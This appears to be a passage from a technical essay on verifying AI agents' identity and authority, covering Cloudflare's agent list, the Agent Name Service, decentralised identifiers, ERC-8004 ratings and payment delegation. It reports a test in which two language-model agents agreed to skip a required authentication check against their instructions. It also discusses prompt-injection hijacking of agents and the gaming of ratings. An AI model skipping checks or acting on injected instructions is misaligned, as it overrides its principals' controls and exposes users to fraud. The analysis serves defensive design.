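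Cloudflare responds that it controls neither the protocol nor the decision about which traffic to allow. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) says that anyone can implement the standards Cloudflare uses, that site owners choose their own suppliers, and that "Cloudflare is one option, not the whole stack". *BotBase for Operators* (Laxman) adds that each site owner ultimately decides which traffic to allow. Customers who want to check signatures themselves can ask Cloudflare to switch off its own check.

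Spamhaus defends its blocklists in much the same way, and its defence is weak for the same reason: most people follow the advice. Cloudflare also has interests that Spamhaus lacks. It runs a remote browser for agents, which it classed as a signed agent on the day it created the category, so it judges both its own product and those of competitors. Galilee and colleagues promise that Cloudflare's products get no privileged path, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

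Cloudflare has made admission fairer to applicants. Operators complained that the application form was a "black box", and until August 2026 they had to email support to learn whether anyone had read their application. They can now see its status and the reasons for any rejection, then correct the application and resubmit it. Applications per year have grown about sevenfold since 2023, so software now does much of the review. It checks for duplicates, tests whether the operator's proof of identity works, and passes doubtful cases to staff. Laxman does not mention an appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare.

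On balance, Cloudflare comes close to being a gatekeeper for agents, mostly because of its defaults. If it refuses an agent, about a fifth of websites can become hard for that agent to reach. The agent can still visit the other four-fifths, and any site owner who uses Cloudflare can let it in. Chrome has more power over certificate issuers, because its refusal to trust one can make that issuer's certificates useless everywhere. Cloudflare's gatekeeping would be worse if other large networks copied its list, or if they all came to rely on the same few criteria.

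The working group has a duty to consider this problem. An early *DRAFT Charter* barred it from creating any new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The approved version is milder and calls for the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and to publish a document on, among other things, the effects on the openness of the web. That document was due in August 2026, before the group had adopted any draft. A protocol that anyone can use has no architectural bottleneck, so the group could meet the approved wording even if access still depended on one company's list.

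### Lists that anyone can curate

The most promising remedy comes partly from Cloudflare itself. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple registry format, a text file listing the web addresses where agents' keys can be found. Amazon needed such a format because it wanted to give each AgentCore customer its own key, and sites couldn't practically collect thousands of addresses by hand. Anyone can write such a file and put it on a public server or send it by email. A university might keep a list of research agents, for example, or a hotel association a list of booking agents. Cloudflare publishes its own list in this format, so sites that aren't its customers can use it too.

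A site can combine several lists:

agents admitted = (list A ∪ list B ∪ …) − agents that the site blocks itself

An agent needs to be on only one of a site's lists, whereas a certificate issuer needs to be on every browser maker's list. No single list keeper can therefore exclude an agent from sites that use several lists. The drawback is that a site's vetting is only as strict as its laxest list. If the hotel association approves anyone who pays, unvetted agents can get into its members' sites however strict their other lists are. Each site can at least drop a bad list without waiting for anyone else, if someone there notices the problem.

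*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) develops the idea. The working group had not adopted this draft when it was published in June. List keepers could send subscribers a signed notice whenever they added or removed an agent, and the subscribers would then fetch the list again. Subscribers could therefore respond faster to a stolen key, although removing the operator would also cut off its genuine requests. The draft also permits private lists that only authorised sites can read. These would help a keeper that does not want to reveal its members, but an agent might never learn which lists had left it out.

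Open registries need sites that use them. In October 2025, Cloudflare provided a demonstration for one kind of web server and said it was working to bring outside lists into its own products. Laxman's announcement ten months later describes only Cloudflare's directory. If Cloudflare let customers select another organisation's list as easily as its own, much of the case against it would no longer apply. Until then, the format mainly helps sites that run their own filters, which already depended least on Cloudflare.

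List keepers would also need information to judge agents by. Guerreiro and colleagues propose an "agent card", a file in which the operator can give its name, a contact address, the agent's purpose, the rate of requests to expect and the parts of robots.txt that it obeys. The operator fills in the card itself, and nearly every field is optional. A signature on the card would show that nobody had altered it, but a list keeper would still have to check whether the contents were true.

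## Directories and credentials for agents

Web Bot Auth lets a website recognise a visiting agent, but the working group's charter leaves out traffic between agents. Suppose the hotel now has its own booking agent, and the traveller's agent, run by Roomfinder, tries to reserve a room through it. Roomfinder's agent has to find the hotel's agent, check that it belongs to the hotel, and show the hotel whose agent is asking. Two widely used protocols, Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), define how agents exchange messages with each other and with tools, but neither establishes whether the other side is trustworthy.

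Engineers are building two kinds of naming system for agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS) relies on domain names and certificates. Decentralised identifiers let an operator name an agent without using a domain, and other parties can then issue signed statements about the agent. Supporters of both say that no gatekeeper is needed.

### Registering with the Agent Name Service

The first proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), described a directory in which a registration authority would check each applicant and the legal entity behind it. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) simplified the design in April. Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would launch ANS as an open standard. It says the project started on 10 November with the support of 11 organisations. The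 specifications are still drafts (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*), so details of the April design may change.

The hotel would register its booking agent as follows:

1. The hotel's software sends the registration authority the agent's domain, a version number, at least one address for reaching the agent, and a public key.
2. The authority checks that the hotel controls the domain, with the same kind of challenge that issuers of web certificates use.
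3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent.
4. The authority enters the registration in a public, append-only log like those for web certificates.
5. The authority sends back the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the hotel publishes.

The agent's full name contains both its version and its domain:

`ans://v1.0.0.bookings.harbourhotel.example`

The agent needs two certificates because the domain stays the same while the version changes:

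| | Server certificate | Identity certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | The domain | The domain and the version |
| Who issues it | Any public certificate authority | A private certificate authority that works with the registration authority |
| When the hotel needs a new one | At the usual renewal | At renewal and with every new version |
| Who decides whether the issuer counts | Mostly the browser root programmes | Whoever installs the private authority's root key in the caller's software |

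The CA/Browser Forum's rules forbid public issuers from putting `ans://` names in website certificates, so ANS has to use a private issuer. Some other drafts would add agent fields to ordinary certificates, which would keep the web's existing issuers in charge. Others would set up one central registry for all agents, which would create a gatekeeper by design.

### Looking up an agent

Roomfinder's agent starts from the hotel's domain and asks the DNS for a record like this one:

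```
_ans.bookings.harbourhotel.example
  "v=ans1; version=v1.0.0; p=a2a;
   url=https://bookings.harbourhotel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json"
```

The record gives the version, the protocol (A2A) and the address of a file that describes the agent. If the hotel has published several versions, Roomfinder's agent picks the highest. DNS-AID, a separate project that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in May, also helps agents find each other through the DNS. According to Courtney and colleagues, a client uses DNS-AID to learn where to connect and ANS to learn whether to trust the agent there.

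A second ANS record leads to the agent's entry in the log. The caller can then choose how much to check:

| Level | What the caller checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The server certificate, as a browser would |
| Silver | Also that the certificate's hash matches one in the hotel's DNS records, which must carry signatures of their own |
| Gold | Also that the log contains the registration |

The level names could mislead people, because a level describes how thoroughly the caller checked, not how good the agent is. The hotel's agent can also check its caller by asking Roomfinder's agent for an identity certificate and verifying it against the private authority's root key.

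In Courtney and colleagues' design, a caller that cannot reach the log falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block the connection could therefore hide that the authority has revoked a registration. Browsers' revocation checks used to fail in the same way. An agent can also attach a signed receipt from the log to its description file, so that callers don't need to contact the log. But the receipt only proves that the agent registered at some point, and it stays valid even if the authority later revokes the registration.

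### What a version number proves

Under ANS, every change to an agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry. Courtney and colleagues want to prevent a supplier from passing a security audit and then quietly updating its model while its certificate stays valid. An auditor can tie a report to version 1.0.0, so a caller that encounters version 1.1.0 knows that the audit covered a different version. Both versions can run side by side. To undo a faulty update, the operator registers the old code again under a new version number. The agent's reputation can carry over because its domain has not changed.

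All this depends on the operator declaring the change. If the hotel swaps the model and keeps calling the agent 1.0.0, the certificate still works. Monitoring services compare the agent's DNS records and description file with the log, but they cannot detect which model is running. Courtney and colleagues leave proving what software is running to future work. The Linux Foundation therefore promised too much in June when it said users could verify whether an agent's code remained "authentic and unchanged".

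A second gap is that registration with ANS would not stop impostors. Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent that must wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and cannot tell it from an impostor at a lookalike domain. The impostor could register an agent at that domain and pass every check up to Gold.

The supplier's Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that stays with a company whichever domains it uses, would be more helpful. The April design makes this code optional, whereas the 2025 proposal required the authority to validate every applicant's legal entity. The change makes registration cheaper and faster, but a basic ANS registration now proves little more about the operator than an ordinary web certificate does.

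### Who runs the registration authority

Courtney and colleagues themselves describe the registration authority and the log as "chokepoints". Anyone may run either, and there can be several authorities. GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* describes a working registry with a log at a GoDaddy address. GoDaddy's public certificate authority signs the agents' server certificates unless operators supply their own. According to GoDaddy's developer guide, *Registration*, the registration authority always issues the identity certificates.

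A company that runs both the authority and the log could forge a registration with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues suggest publishing the log's top hash on an outside ledger and, later, having one company register agents while another keeps the log. Publishing the hash would make it possible to detect changes to old entries, but not entries that were false from the start.

The design limits removals more carefully. The authority may not act on a report from a single monitoring service and must confirm the fault itself. It then hides the agent from directories, a reversible step, before considering permanent revocation. These rules protect the hotel from a malicious monitor but not from the authority. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration, fees and control of the root keys to a later paper on governance.

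Wei Chen of Infoblox, which helped develop DNS-AID, said in the June announcement that ANS has "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". Any domain will do, so the namespace is not proprietary, but it is premature to say there is no gatekeeper. For now there is only one authority, and the developer software kit installs only that authority's root key, so an agent that the authority refuses cannot get an identity certificate that other agents will recognise. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out that companies in the domain business also gain commercially if every agent needs a domain name.

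### One exchange with decentralised identifiers

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a string that points to a short public file, the DID document, which contains the holder's public keys and the addresses for reaching it. An operator can generate the keys and publish the document without asking anyone. Most designs put the document on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, though some use an ordinary web server. The operator can replace a key by updating the document, and the agent keeps the same DID.

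A DID proves only that its holder has the matching key. Any other information about the holder comes from verifiable credentials, which are attestations in a standard format. For example, the hotel's agent could present a credential to Roomfinder's agent to prove that it belongs to a real hotel.

*Issue.* The hotel's agent asks a national hotel association for a credential. The association checks its membership records, asks the hotel to confirm that the agent is its own, and signs a statement:

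*s*₁ = Sign(association's key, agent's DID, "belongs to Harbour Hotel, a member", expiry date)

*Presentation.* Some weeks later, Roomfinder's agent contacts the hotel's agent and sends it a random number. The hotel's agent returns the credential and the number under its own signature:

*s*₂ = Sign(agent's key, credential, random number)

*Check.* Roomfinder's software then goes through five steps:

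1. It fetches the hotel agent's key from the DID document and verifies *s*₂ and the random number, so that nobody can reuse a recorded answer.
2. It fetches the association's key in the same way and verifies *s*₁.
3. It checks that the credential names the DID of the agent that presented it.
4. It checks the expiry date.
5. It looks for the association on Roomfinder's list of accepted issuers.

Roomfinder's agent then proves its own identity in the same way. The association takes no part in the presentation, so it does not learn which agents the hotel deals with.

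A swindler can pass the first four steps by creating one DID for his agent and another for an invented hotel association, then using the second to sign a valid credential for the agent. Only the fifth step stops him, and it is the only one that depends on Roomfinder's judgement rather than on computation.

### AgentDID

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, built a system like this that also checks the agent's current condition. Each agent has an administrative key that can change its DID document and a separate key that signs its daily messages, so a thief who steals the signing key cannot take over the agent's name.

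Before certifying an agent's claim to run a particular model, an issuer checks the agent's text for that model's watermark. The watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's provider uses a secret key to leave in all the text the model produces. A matching public key lets anyone detect the pattern but not copy it. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and accepts the claim if the reply contains the watermark.

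This is a neat idea because it needs neither special hardware nor the provider's help during the test. However, it works only for models with such a watermark, and Xu and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works. An operator could also forward the issuer's prompt to the expensive model it claims to use and do its real work with a cheap one. The issuer runs the test before signing the credential, so it wouldn't notice a later change of model until the next test.

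At the time of a transaction, the receiving agent can make two further checks. In a readiness probe, the other agent must summarise a short text, look up the date and compute the text's hash within a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is online and that its tools work. In a context check, both agents hash their record of the conversation and compare the results, which reveals whether one has lost part of it. Neither check would expose an agent that had picked up a prompt injection on another website, as long as it still did the task and kept a correct record of the conversation.

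Xu and colleagues ran the system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Registering a DID took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88 on the real network. A full exchange took about 13.5 seconds, including 6.5 seconds for authentication, most of which was spent waiting for the blockchain. The time stayed about the same whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran the procedure at once, and with 50 pairs the system completed 3.25 exchanges per second. These results are encouraging but far from the scale needed for the "millions of AI agents" the system is meant to serve. An exchange of this length is acceptable for a hotel booking but far too slow for an agent that calls dozens of services to complete one task.

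The paper's security proof assumes that issuers do their work correctly, and each receiving agent keeps a list of trusted issuers, although the full title describes the authentication as "trustless". Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, criticise this dependence in an earlier DID scheme, where an attacker who compromised an issuer could have it vouch for a swapped model undetected. They propose tying the identity to a hash of the model and comparing the agent's behaviour over time with the model's expected behaviour. This might detect a swap without an issuer's help, but it would not show Roomfinder whether the agent belonged to a hotel.

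### When the language model runs the procedure

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the Technical University of Berlin that has two organisations with two agents each. Ordinary software made and verified the signatures. A language model controlled everything else, following written instructions on what to send, what to check and in which order. The researchers wanted the model in charge because it can interpret credentials written in plain language, so organisations would not have to agree on a common format.

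Several OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation were each tested on the procedure 100 times within each organisation and ten times between the two. GPT-4.1 succeeded nearly every time in one organisation and between the two. It often failed in the other organisation, although the instructions were almost the same. Some agents lost track of data they had already received and asked for it again. Others finished authenticating and then waited indefinitely. In several runs the model misspelled or dropped a field while copying a credential, so the signature no longer matched.

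All but one of these failures were harmless, because a broken credential leads to a refusal. In the exception, one agent failed to authenticate itself, but the two agents agreed that checking one side was enough and issued a credential, against their instructions. No signature was forged. The software for checking credentials was in place, but the agents did not insist on using it.

One such incident in hundreds of runs is too few to estimate a rate, and current models would probably make fewer copying errors. But if a model can decide to skip a check, an attacker can persuade it to do so. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into fixed code and let the model decide only when to start an exchange, what to disclose and how to interpret the claims. This division seems right, but a credential that contains free text still lets its issuer pass instructions to another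 company's agent.

### ERC-8004 and its ratings

The largest public trial of agent identities so far uses ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It started on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and has three parts:

| Registry | What it records | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner and the address of a file that describes it | Anyone who pays the transaction fee |
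| Reputation | Scores for agents, with free-form labels | Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators |
| Validation | Independent checks of an agent's work, for example by repeating it | Validators |

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could presumably get the agent's good ratings along with its name.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation on any of the three.

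| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings from reviewers flagged as linked | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

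Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The number of working agents could be lower, because some of those services may not respond, or higher, because an agent with a faulty file may still work. More than half of the registrations on Ethereum did not point to any file. Nearly half of Ethereum's agents were registered in bulk, through 446 transactions.

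To find linked reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to whoever first funded it and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source does not prove that the ratings are false, since a company that honestly tests agents around the clock might fund all its reviewing accounts from one wallet. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

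Even so, other evidence suggests that hardly any of the ratings give a stranger a reason to believe them. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no proof of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use. Groups of linked accounts gave the same labels and scores to long lists of agents, and one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Nobody has measured how many of the ratings are false.

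Faking a score takes very little. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the standard sets almost no limits on the size of a rating. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1) × target − *n* × *m*

moves the average to any target. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would help less than one might expect. To lift an agent from an average of *m* to a target, an attacker would then need

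*k* = *n* × (target − *m*) / (100 − target)

top ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent on each blockchain needs one, at a cost of a few cents at most. On Base, the median agent had received payments worth about 259 times that cost, though this was still only $0.70.

The averages would mean little even if every reviewer were honest, because they use the same field for different things. Some enter stars out of five, others a percentage or an agent's revenue in dollars. Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed units for each label, medians instead of averages, proof of a transaction with each rating, and a cap on the influence of accounts with the same funder. The last two would make fake ratings more expensive but would also make it harder for a newcomer to earn a first honest rating.

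ERC-8004's designers did not intend the raw average as a measure of trust. The registry's summary function requires the user to name the reviewers whose ratings should count, and the designers expected other services to rate the reviewers. Those services barely exist yet, so a party that consults the registry has to decide whose word to accept, as Roomfinder does at step five.

### Whose word counts

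With a free choice of issuers, a receiving party accepts an agent if at least one issuer that it trusts has vouched for it. The three designs differ mainly in who makes that choice:

| Design | Who can create a name | Whose word gives it value | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | Anyone with a domain | Registration authorities and auditors | At present, mostly whoever sets the defaults in the software kit |
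| DIDs with credentials | Anyone with a key pair | Issuers of credentials | Each receiving party |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the fee | Reviewers and, later, validators | Each party that reads the ratings |

The claim that nobody needs to be a gatekeeper is strongest for DIDs. No company can strike an issuer off everyone's list, as a browser maker can with a certificate authority, because there is no common list. But separate lists are a nuisance for honest agents. Suppose there are 100 issuers and each receiving party accepts five of them at random. An agent with one credential gets in at 5% of places. With ten credentials, it gets in at about 42%:

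1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

If every receiving party copied the same list of five issuers, an agent would need only one credential. Real choices would not be random, and well-known issuers would appear on many lists, but sharing a list still saves agents money and receiving parties effort. Whoever keeps the shared list can then shut an issuer out.

Courtney and colleagues propose such a list for ANS. A "Federation Registry" would hold the root keys of all compliant registration authorities, and the software kit would download them. A standards body modelled on the CA/Browser Forum would govern the authorities, and issuers of other claims, such as audit reports, would also be accredited. The draft does not settle who would judge compliance. The comparison with the Forum offers limited reassurance, because browser makers, rather than the Forum, decide which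 issuers to trust on the web. In ANS, whoever controlled the contents of the download would have that power, unless developers edited the list.

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues instead suggest adapting the lists of trusted issuers that public authorities already determine, monitor and publish for people and companies under the EU's eIDAS regulation. The adapted lists would cover agents that act on behalf of those people and companies. An issuer removed from a list would at least be dealing with a body bound by law, unlike an issuer dropped by Chrome. Such lists suit claims about who an operator is, but they would not suit claims about how well an agent behaves unless governments also wanted to supervise the testing of agents. A receiving party outside the EU would have no obligation to use them.

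ANS also allows competing "trust indexes", services that would read the public logs, add outside evidence such as audits and disputes, and publish a score for each agent. Helixa is an early example of the same idea. It computes its own scores for agents on Base and ignores ERC-8004's average. As with competing lists of signed agents, several indexes would limit one another's power, but an agent that deserved a poor score on one index could still find customers who used another.

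## Proof of whom an agent acts for: payments and delegation

Signatures and directories let a shop confirm that Roomfinder runs the agent placing an order, but not that a customer asked for it. The agent signs with the same key whether a traveller told it to buy a suitcase, it misread her message, or it followed instructions on a malicious webpage. If she later tells her bank that she never ordered the suitcase, the shop can prove that Roomfinder's agent placed the order, but not that she requested it.

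Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, splits the question of who placed an order into three: which agent placed it, whom the agent acts for, and whether that person told the agent to place it. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent but doesn't show whom it acts for or what that person told it to do.

Many agents log in as the user. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's access token. If a prompt injection makes it export the customer list, every log shows the employee doing so. With delegation, the user instead grants the agent limited authority in a form that others can check. OAuth, the standard that lets one service into a user's account at another, has had a way to name both the user and the agent in a single token since January 2020. Darinor's impression is that most agent developers have never heard of this feature.

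### One purchase, up to $200, before Friday

A delegation token is a signed file that sets out what an agent may do for a user, within what limits and until when. Suppose that on Saturday 5 December the traveller lets Roomfinder's agent make one purchase of up to $200 before Friday. Her phone shows her the terms, she approves them, and the phone signs this grant:

```
grant:    7f3a
from:     traveller's public key
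to:       Roomfinder agent's public key
allows:   one purchase, up to 200 USD
expires:  end of Thursday, 10 December 2026
status:   https://wallet.example/grants/7f3a
```

*s*₁ = Sign(traveller's private key, grant)

On Monday the agent finds a suitcase for $180. It sends the shop the grant and an order under its own signature:

*s*₂ = Sign(agent's private key, grant, shop, item, price, time)

The shop's software then makes five checks:

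1. Signer: the traveller's public key verifies *s*₁, and her bank or wallet provider has vouched that the key belongs to the cardholder. Otherwise a swindler could sign a grant from an invented traveller.
2. Holder: the agent's key named in the grant verifies *s*₂, so a thief who copied the grant can't spend it.
3. Limit: $180 is no more than $200.
4. Expiry: Monday is before the end of Thursday.
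5. Cancellation: the status page shows that the traveller has not cancelled the grant and that nobody has used it.

A shop can do the first four alone, but "one purchase" is a limit across all shops. If ten shops skipped the status page, the agent could spend $200 at each, for a total of $2,000. Someone therefore has to count the purchases, and for card payments the obvious candidate is the bank that issued the card, because every payment already passes through it. The traveller could instead name a single shop in the grant, but then the agent could not look for a better price elsewhere.

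### If the agent is hijacked

A hijacked agent still holds its key and the traveller's grant, so both signatures remain valid. The limits decide how much harm it can do:

| What the hijacked agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Buy a $900 laptop | The shop refuses, because the price is over the limit |
| Buy a $190 gift card for the attacker | It succeeds, unless the grant names the goods |
| Pay $190 to a fake luggage shop | It succeeds, unless the grant names the shop or the bank is suspicious |
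| Buy something after the traveller cancels | The shop refuses, if it checks the status page |
| Send the traveller's home address to a stranger | It succeeds, because nobody checks a purchase grant for an email |

The fake shop has no reason to check anything, so it would accept $900 too. A limit therefore protects the traveller properly only if her bank also enforces it. The bank sees the amount and the payee, but usually not what is in the basket, so it can't enforce a rule such as "only a suitcase" without more information from the shop.

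An attacker might also hijack the agent before the traveller signs. The agent probably turns her request into the terms of the grant, so a hijacked agent could write $2,000 into those terms and tell her $200. She needs to see the real terms on a screen the agent does not control.

### Passing the job to a sub-agent

Suppose Roomfinder's agent hands the purchase to a bargain-hunting agent run by another company, Dealhound. Giving Dealhound the private key would let it do anything in the name of Roomfinder's agent. A safer way is to sign a second, narrower grant and attach it to the first:

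*s*₃ = Sign(Roomfinder agent's private key, grant 7f3a, Dealhound agent's public key, "up to 180 USD, before Wednesday")

The shop checks both grants and allows only what both permit. The limit is then the smaller of the two:

min($200, $180) = $180

Dealhound's agent could pass the job on again with even less authority, but never with more. If the traveller cancels grant 7f3a, the later grants also fail, as long as the shop checks the status of 7f3a.

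A spending limit is harder to enforce when an agent splits the budget. If the traveller had allowed several purchases totalling $200, Roomfinder's agent could give two sub-agents $150 each. Each grant would be narrower than hers, but together they would allow $300. A shop can't tell this from the signatures, so whoever tracks the spending has to add up all purchases made under the original grant. The traveller may also object to Dealhound's involvement, because she chose Roomfinder and may never have heard of Dealhound. The grant should therefore state whether the agent can pass it on.

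Existing systems do little of this. OAuth tokens can list the earlier agents in a chain, but the standard treats that list as information only, and a service is supposed to consider just the user and the current agent when deciding whether to grant access. Darinor calls this "a delegation chain nobody enforces yet". Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* mentions proposals at the IETF to tie identity and authority together across several agents. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the subject came up in two working groups and a separate session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting. Flanagan considers delegation and accountability old, poorly solved problems that agents now raise at greater speed and scale.

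### Visa, Mastercard and Google

Payments are further along. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both use Web Bot Auth to recognise agents, but the agent must first register with a payment network. Visa keeps an Agent Directory to help shops tell verified agents from other bots. According to Birch, Mastercard lets only registered agents transact, and they pay with network tokens. A network token replaces the card number in a transaction, and the network can restrict the token or switch it off without replacing the card.

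Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on the user's instructions, which it records in signed "mandates" much like the traveller's grant. If the user is present, she can approve the actual basket. A version released in April 2026 also supports purchases in her absence, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a record of what the user authorised that is designed to work with AP2.

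| | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay | Google AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits agents | Visa | Mastercard | No single body; each company decides whom it accepts |
| What carries a signature | The agent's requests | The agent's requests and, with Verifiable Intent, the user's instructions | The user's instructions |
| Reach in Europe, according to Birch | Live payments with more than 30 banks and merchants in July 2026 | All of Mastercard's card-issuing banks enabled | No figure |

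The last row describes who can take part. Neither network seems to have published how many agent payments it carries, and a bank can be "enabled" without any of its customers having tried the service. But people do use agents to shop. Birch cites Meta's report that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of more than $200. Meta also reported that 10 million people in the United States downloaded the app in 40 days. Analysts' estimates of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in agent-handled sales by 2030 are forecasts, so they are much weaker evidence.

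For now, an operator that wants its agent to shop everywhere may have to support several schemes. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

### Who pays for the wrong suitcase

When a cardholder disputes a payment, her bank can take the money back through the card network from the shop's bank, which recovers it from the shop. The shop usually bears the loss from online fraud, but if the cardholder's bank confirmed her identity at checkout, that bank usually bears it. These rules assume that either the cardholder or a thief made the purchase.

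Suppose the traveller did sign the $200 grant, and the agent bought a child's suitcase by mistake. The card is genuine, the shop made every check, and she did authorise a purchase, so it seems harsh to make the shop pay. Roomfinder made the mistake, but an ordinary card dispute runs between the two banks and the shop, so Roomfinder may not be a party to it. Neither network's public description of its scheme appears to settle who pays in such a case.

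National rules may not settle it either. *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group* (Bacudo, 2026) describes growing fragmentation over liability across Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and South Korea. The Emerging Payments Association Asia has given its new working group 12 months to recommend policies for the six countries.

A grant would at least give the parties evidence to use in a dispute. If the agent had spent $230, the grant would show that it had gone over the limit and that the shop should have refused. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that card payments do not routinely include what the consumer authorised, so the bank handling the dispute may never see the limit. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework that would make this information available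 to the companies handling the payment.

### Why a card network can expel an agent

A card network depends on contracts with banks, which in turn have contracts with cardholders and shops. Operators of shopping agents now have to register too. The network also controls the tokens a shopping agent needs to make payments. If Mastercard cancels an agent's registration and tokens, the agent can no longer pay with them at any shop, and no shop has to update a list.

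Nobody has that position in Web Bot Auth. Operators sign no contract, a block applies only to the site that imposes it, and a blocked operator can return under a new domain.

Card networks have long experience of excluding merchants. Mastercard runs a list called MATCH of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud, and banks must check it before they take on a new merchant. An entry normally lasts five years and includes the owners' names, so the owners can't easily return by founding another company. Networks could keep a similar list of agent operators, and a banned operator would lose far more than the price of a new domain.

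Liability also gives the members a reason to avoid bad payments. A bank or shop that accepts them loses money and finds out within weeks, through disputes.

But a network that can expel a fraudster everywhere can do the same to anyone else. In December 2010, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks although no court had ordered them to. An agent that loses its registration with both would have trouble shopping in much of the world. Card networks can't stop actions that involve no payment, however, such as the false tip in Philadelphia, which cost nothing to send.

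Birch also points out that registering an agent with a network does not give it a portable, legally recognised proof of who its user is and what that user authorised. He hopes Europe's identity wallets will supply that proof. He warns, however, that if the chain of authority begins with a shell company, the agent's credential can be properly signed and still not identify a real person or business behind the agent.

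### The FIDO Alliance

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is trying to turn the companies' separate designs into common standards. It is best known for passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key on the user's device. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. It also announced that its existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

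The first group wants to let users approve an agent's task in a way that resists phishing, and to let agents sign in without holding the user's password. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* also lists audit records and revocation as aims. If a passkey signed the traveller's grant, her phone could show her the real terms, and the agent would never have the key.

Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, sets out three requirements in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026): a verifiable identity for every agent, limits set by a person, and a way to trace each action back to that person, who can withdraw the authority at any time. He argues that no single company should vouch for everyone in these transactions. He also recalls how the browser padlock helped people trust online shops, but the comparison is slightly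 weak because many phishing sites had a padlock too.

FIDO's members are still developing the specifications. A common format would let a small payment company check the same grants that Visa checks, which would make it easier for the company to compete with the large networks, but it would not require Visa to register any particular agent.

### One bad customer behind a shared agent

Most sites sell nothing through the card networks' agent schemes, or have problems that start well before checkout. Cloudflare discusses these sites in its November paper on agents and users. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the paper is mainly about agents that run on an operator's computers, so that a site deals with the operator's machine and not the user's. Sites used to be able to block such intermediaries and ask people to switch them off,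 but Cloudflare argues that this stops working once most traffic comes from agents.

It proposes an "Intermediation Principle", under which the relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security duties, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". For instance, if the hotel has banned a guest for wrecking a room, the ban should still hold when she books through Roomfinder. Any refund the hotel owes her should be the same whether she or an agent made the booking. The operator must also be accountable, because an agent can work around the clock and in parallel, which no user could.

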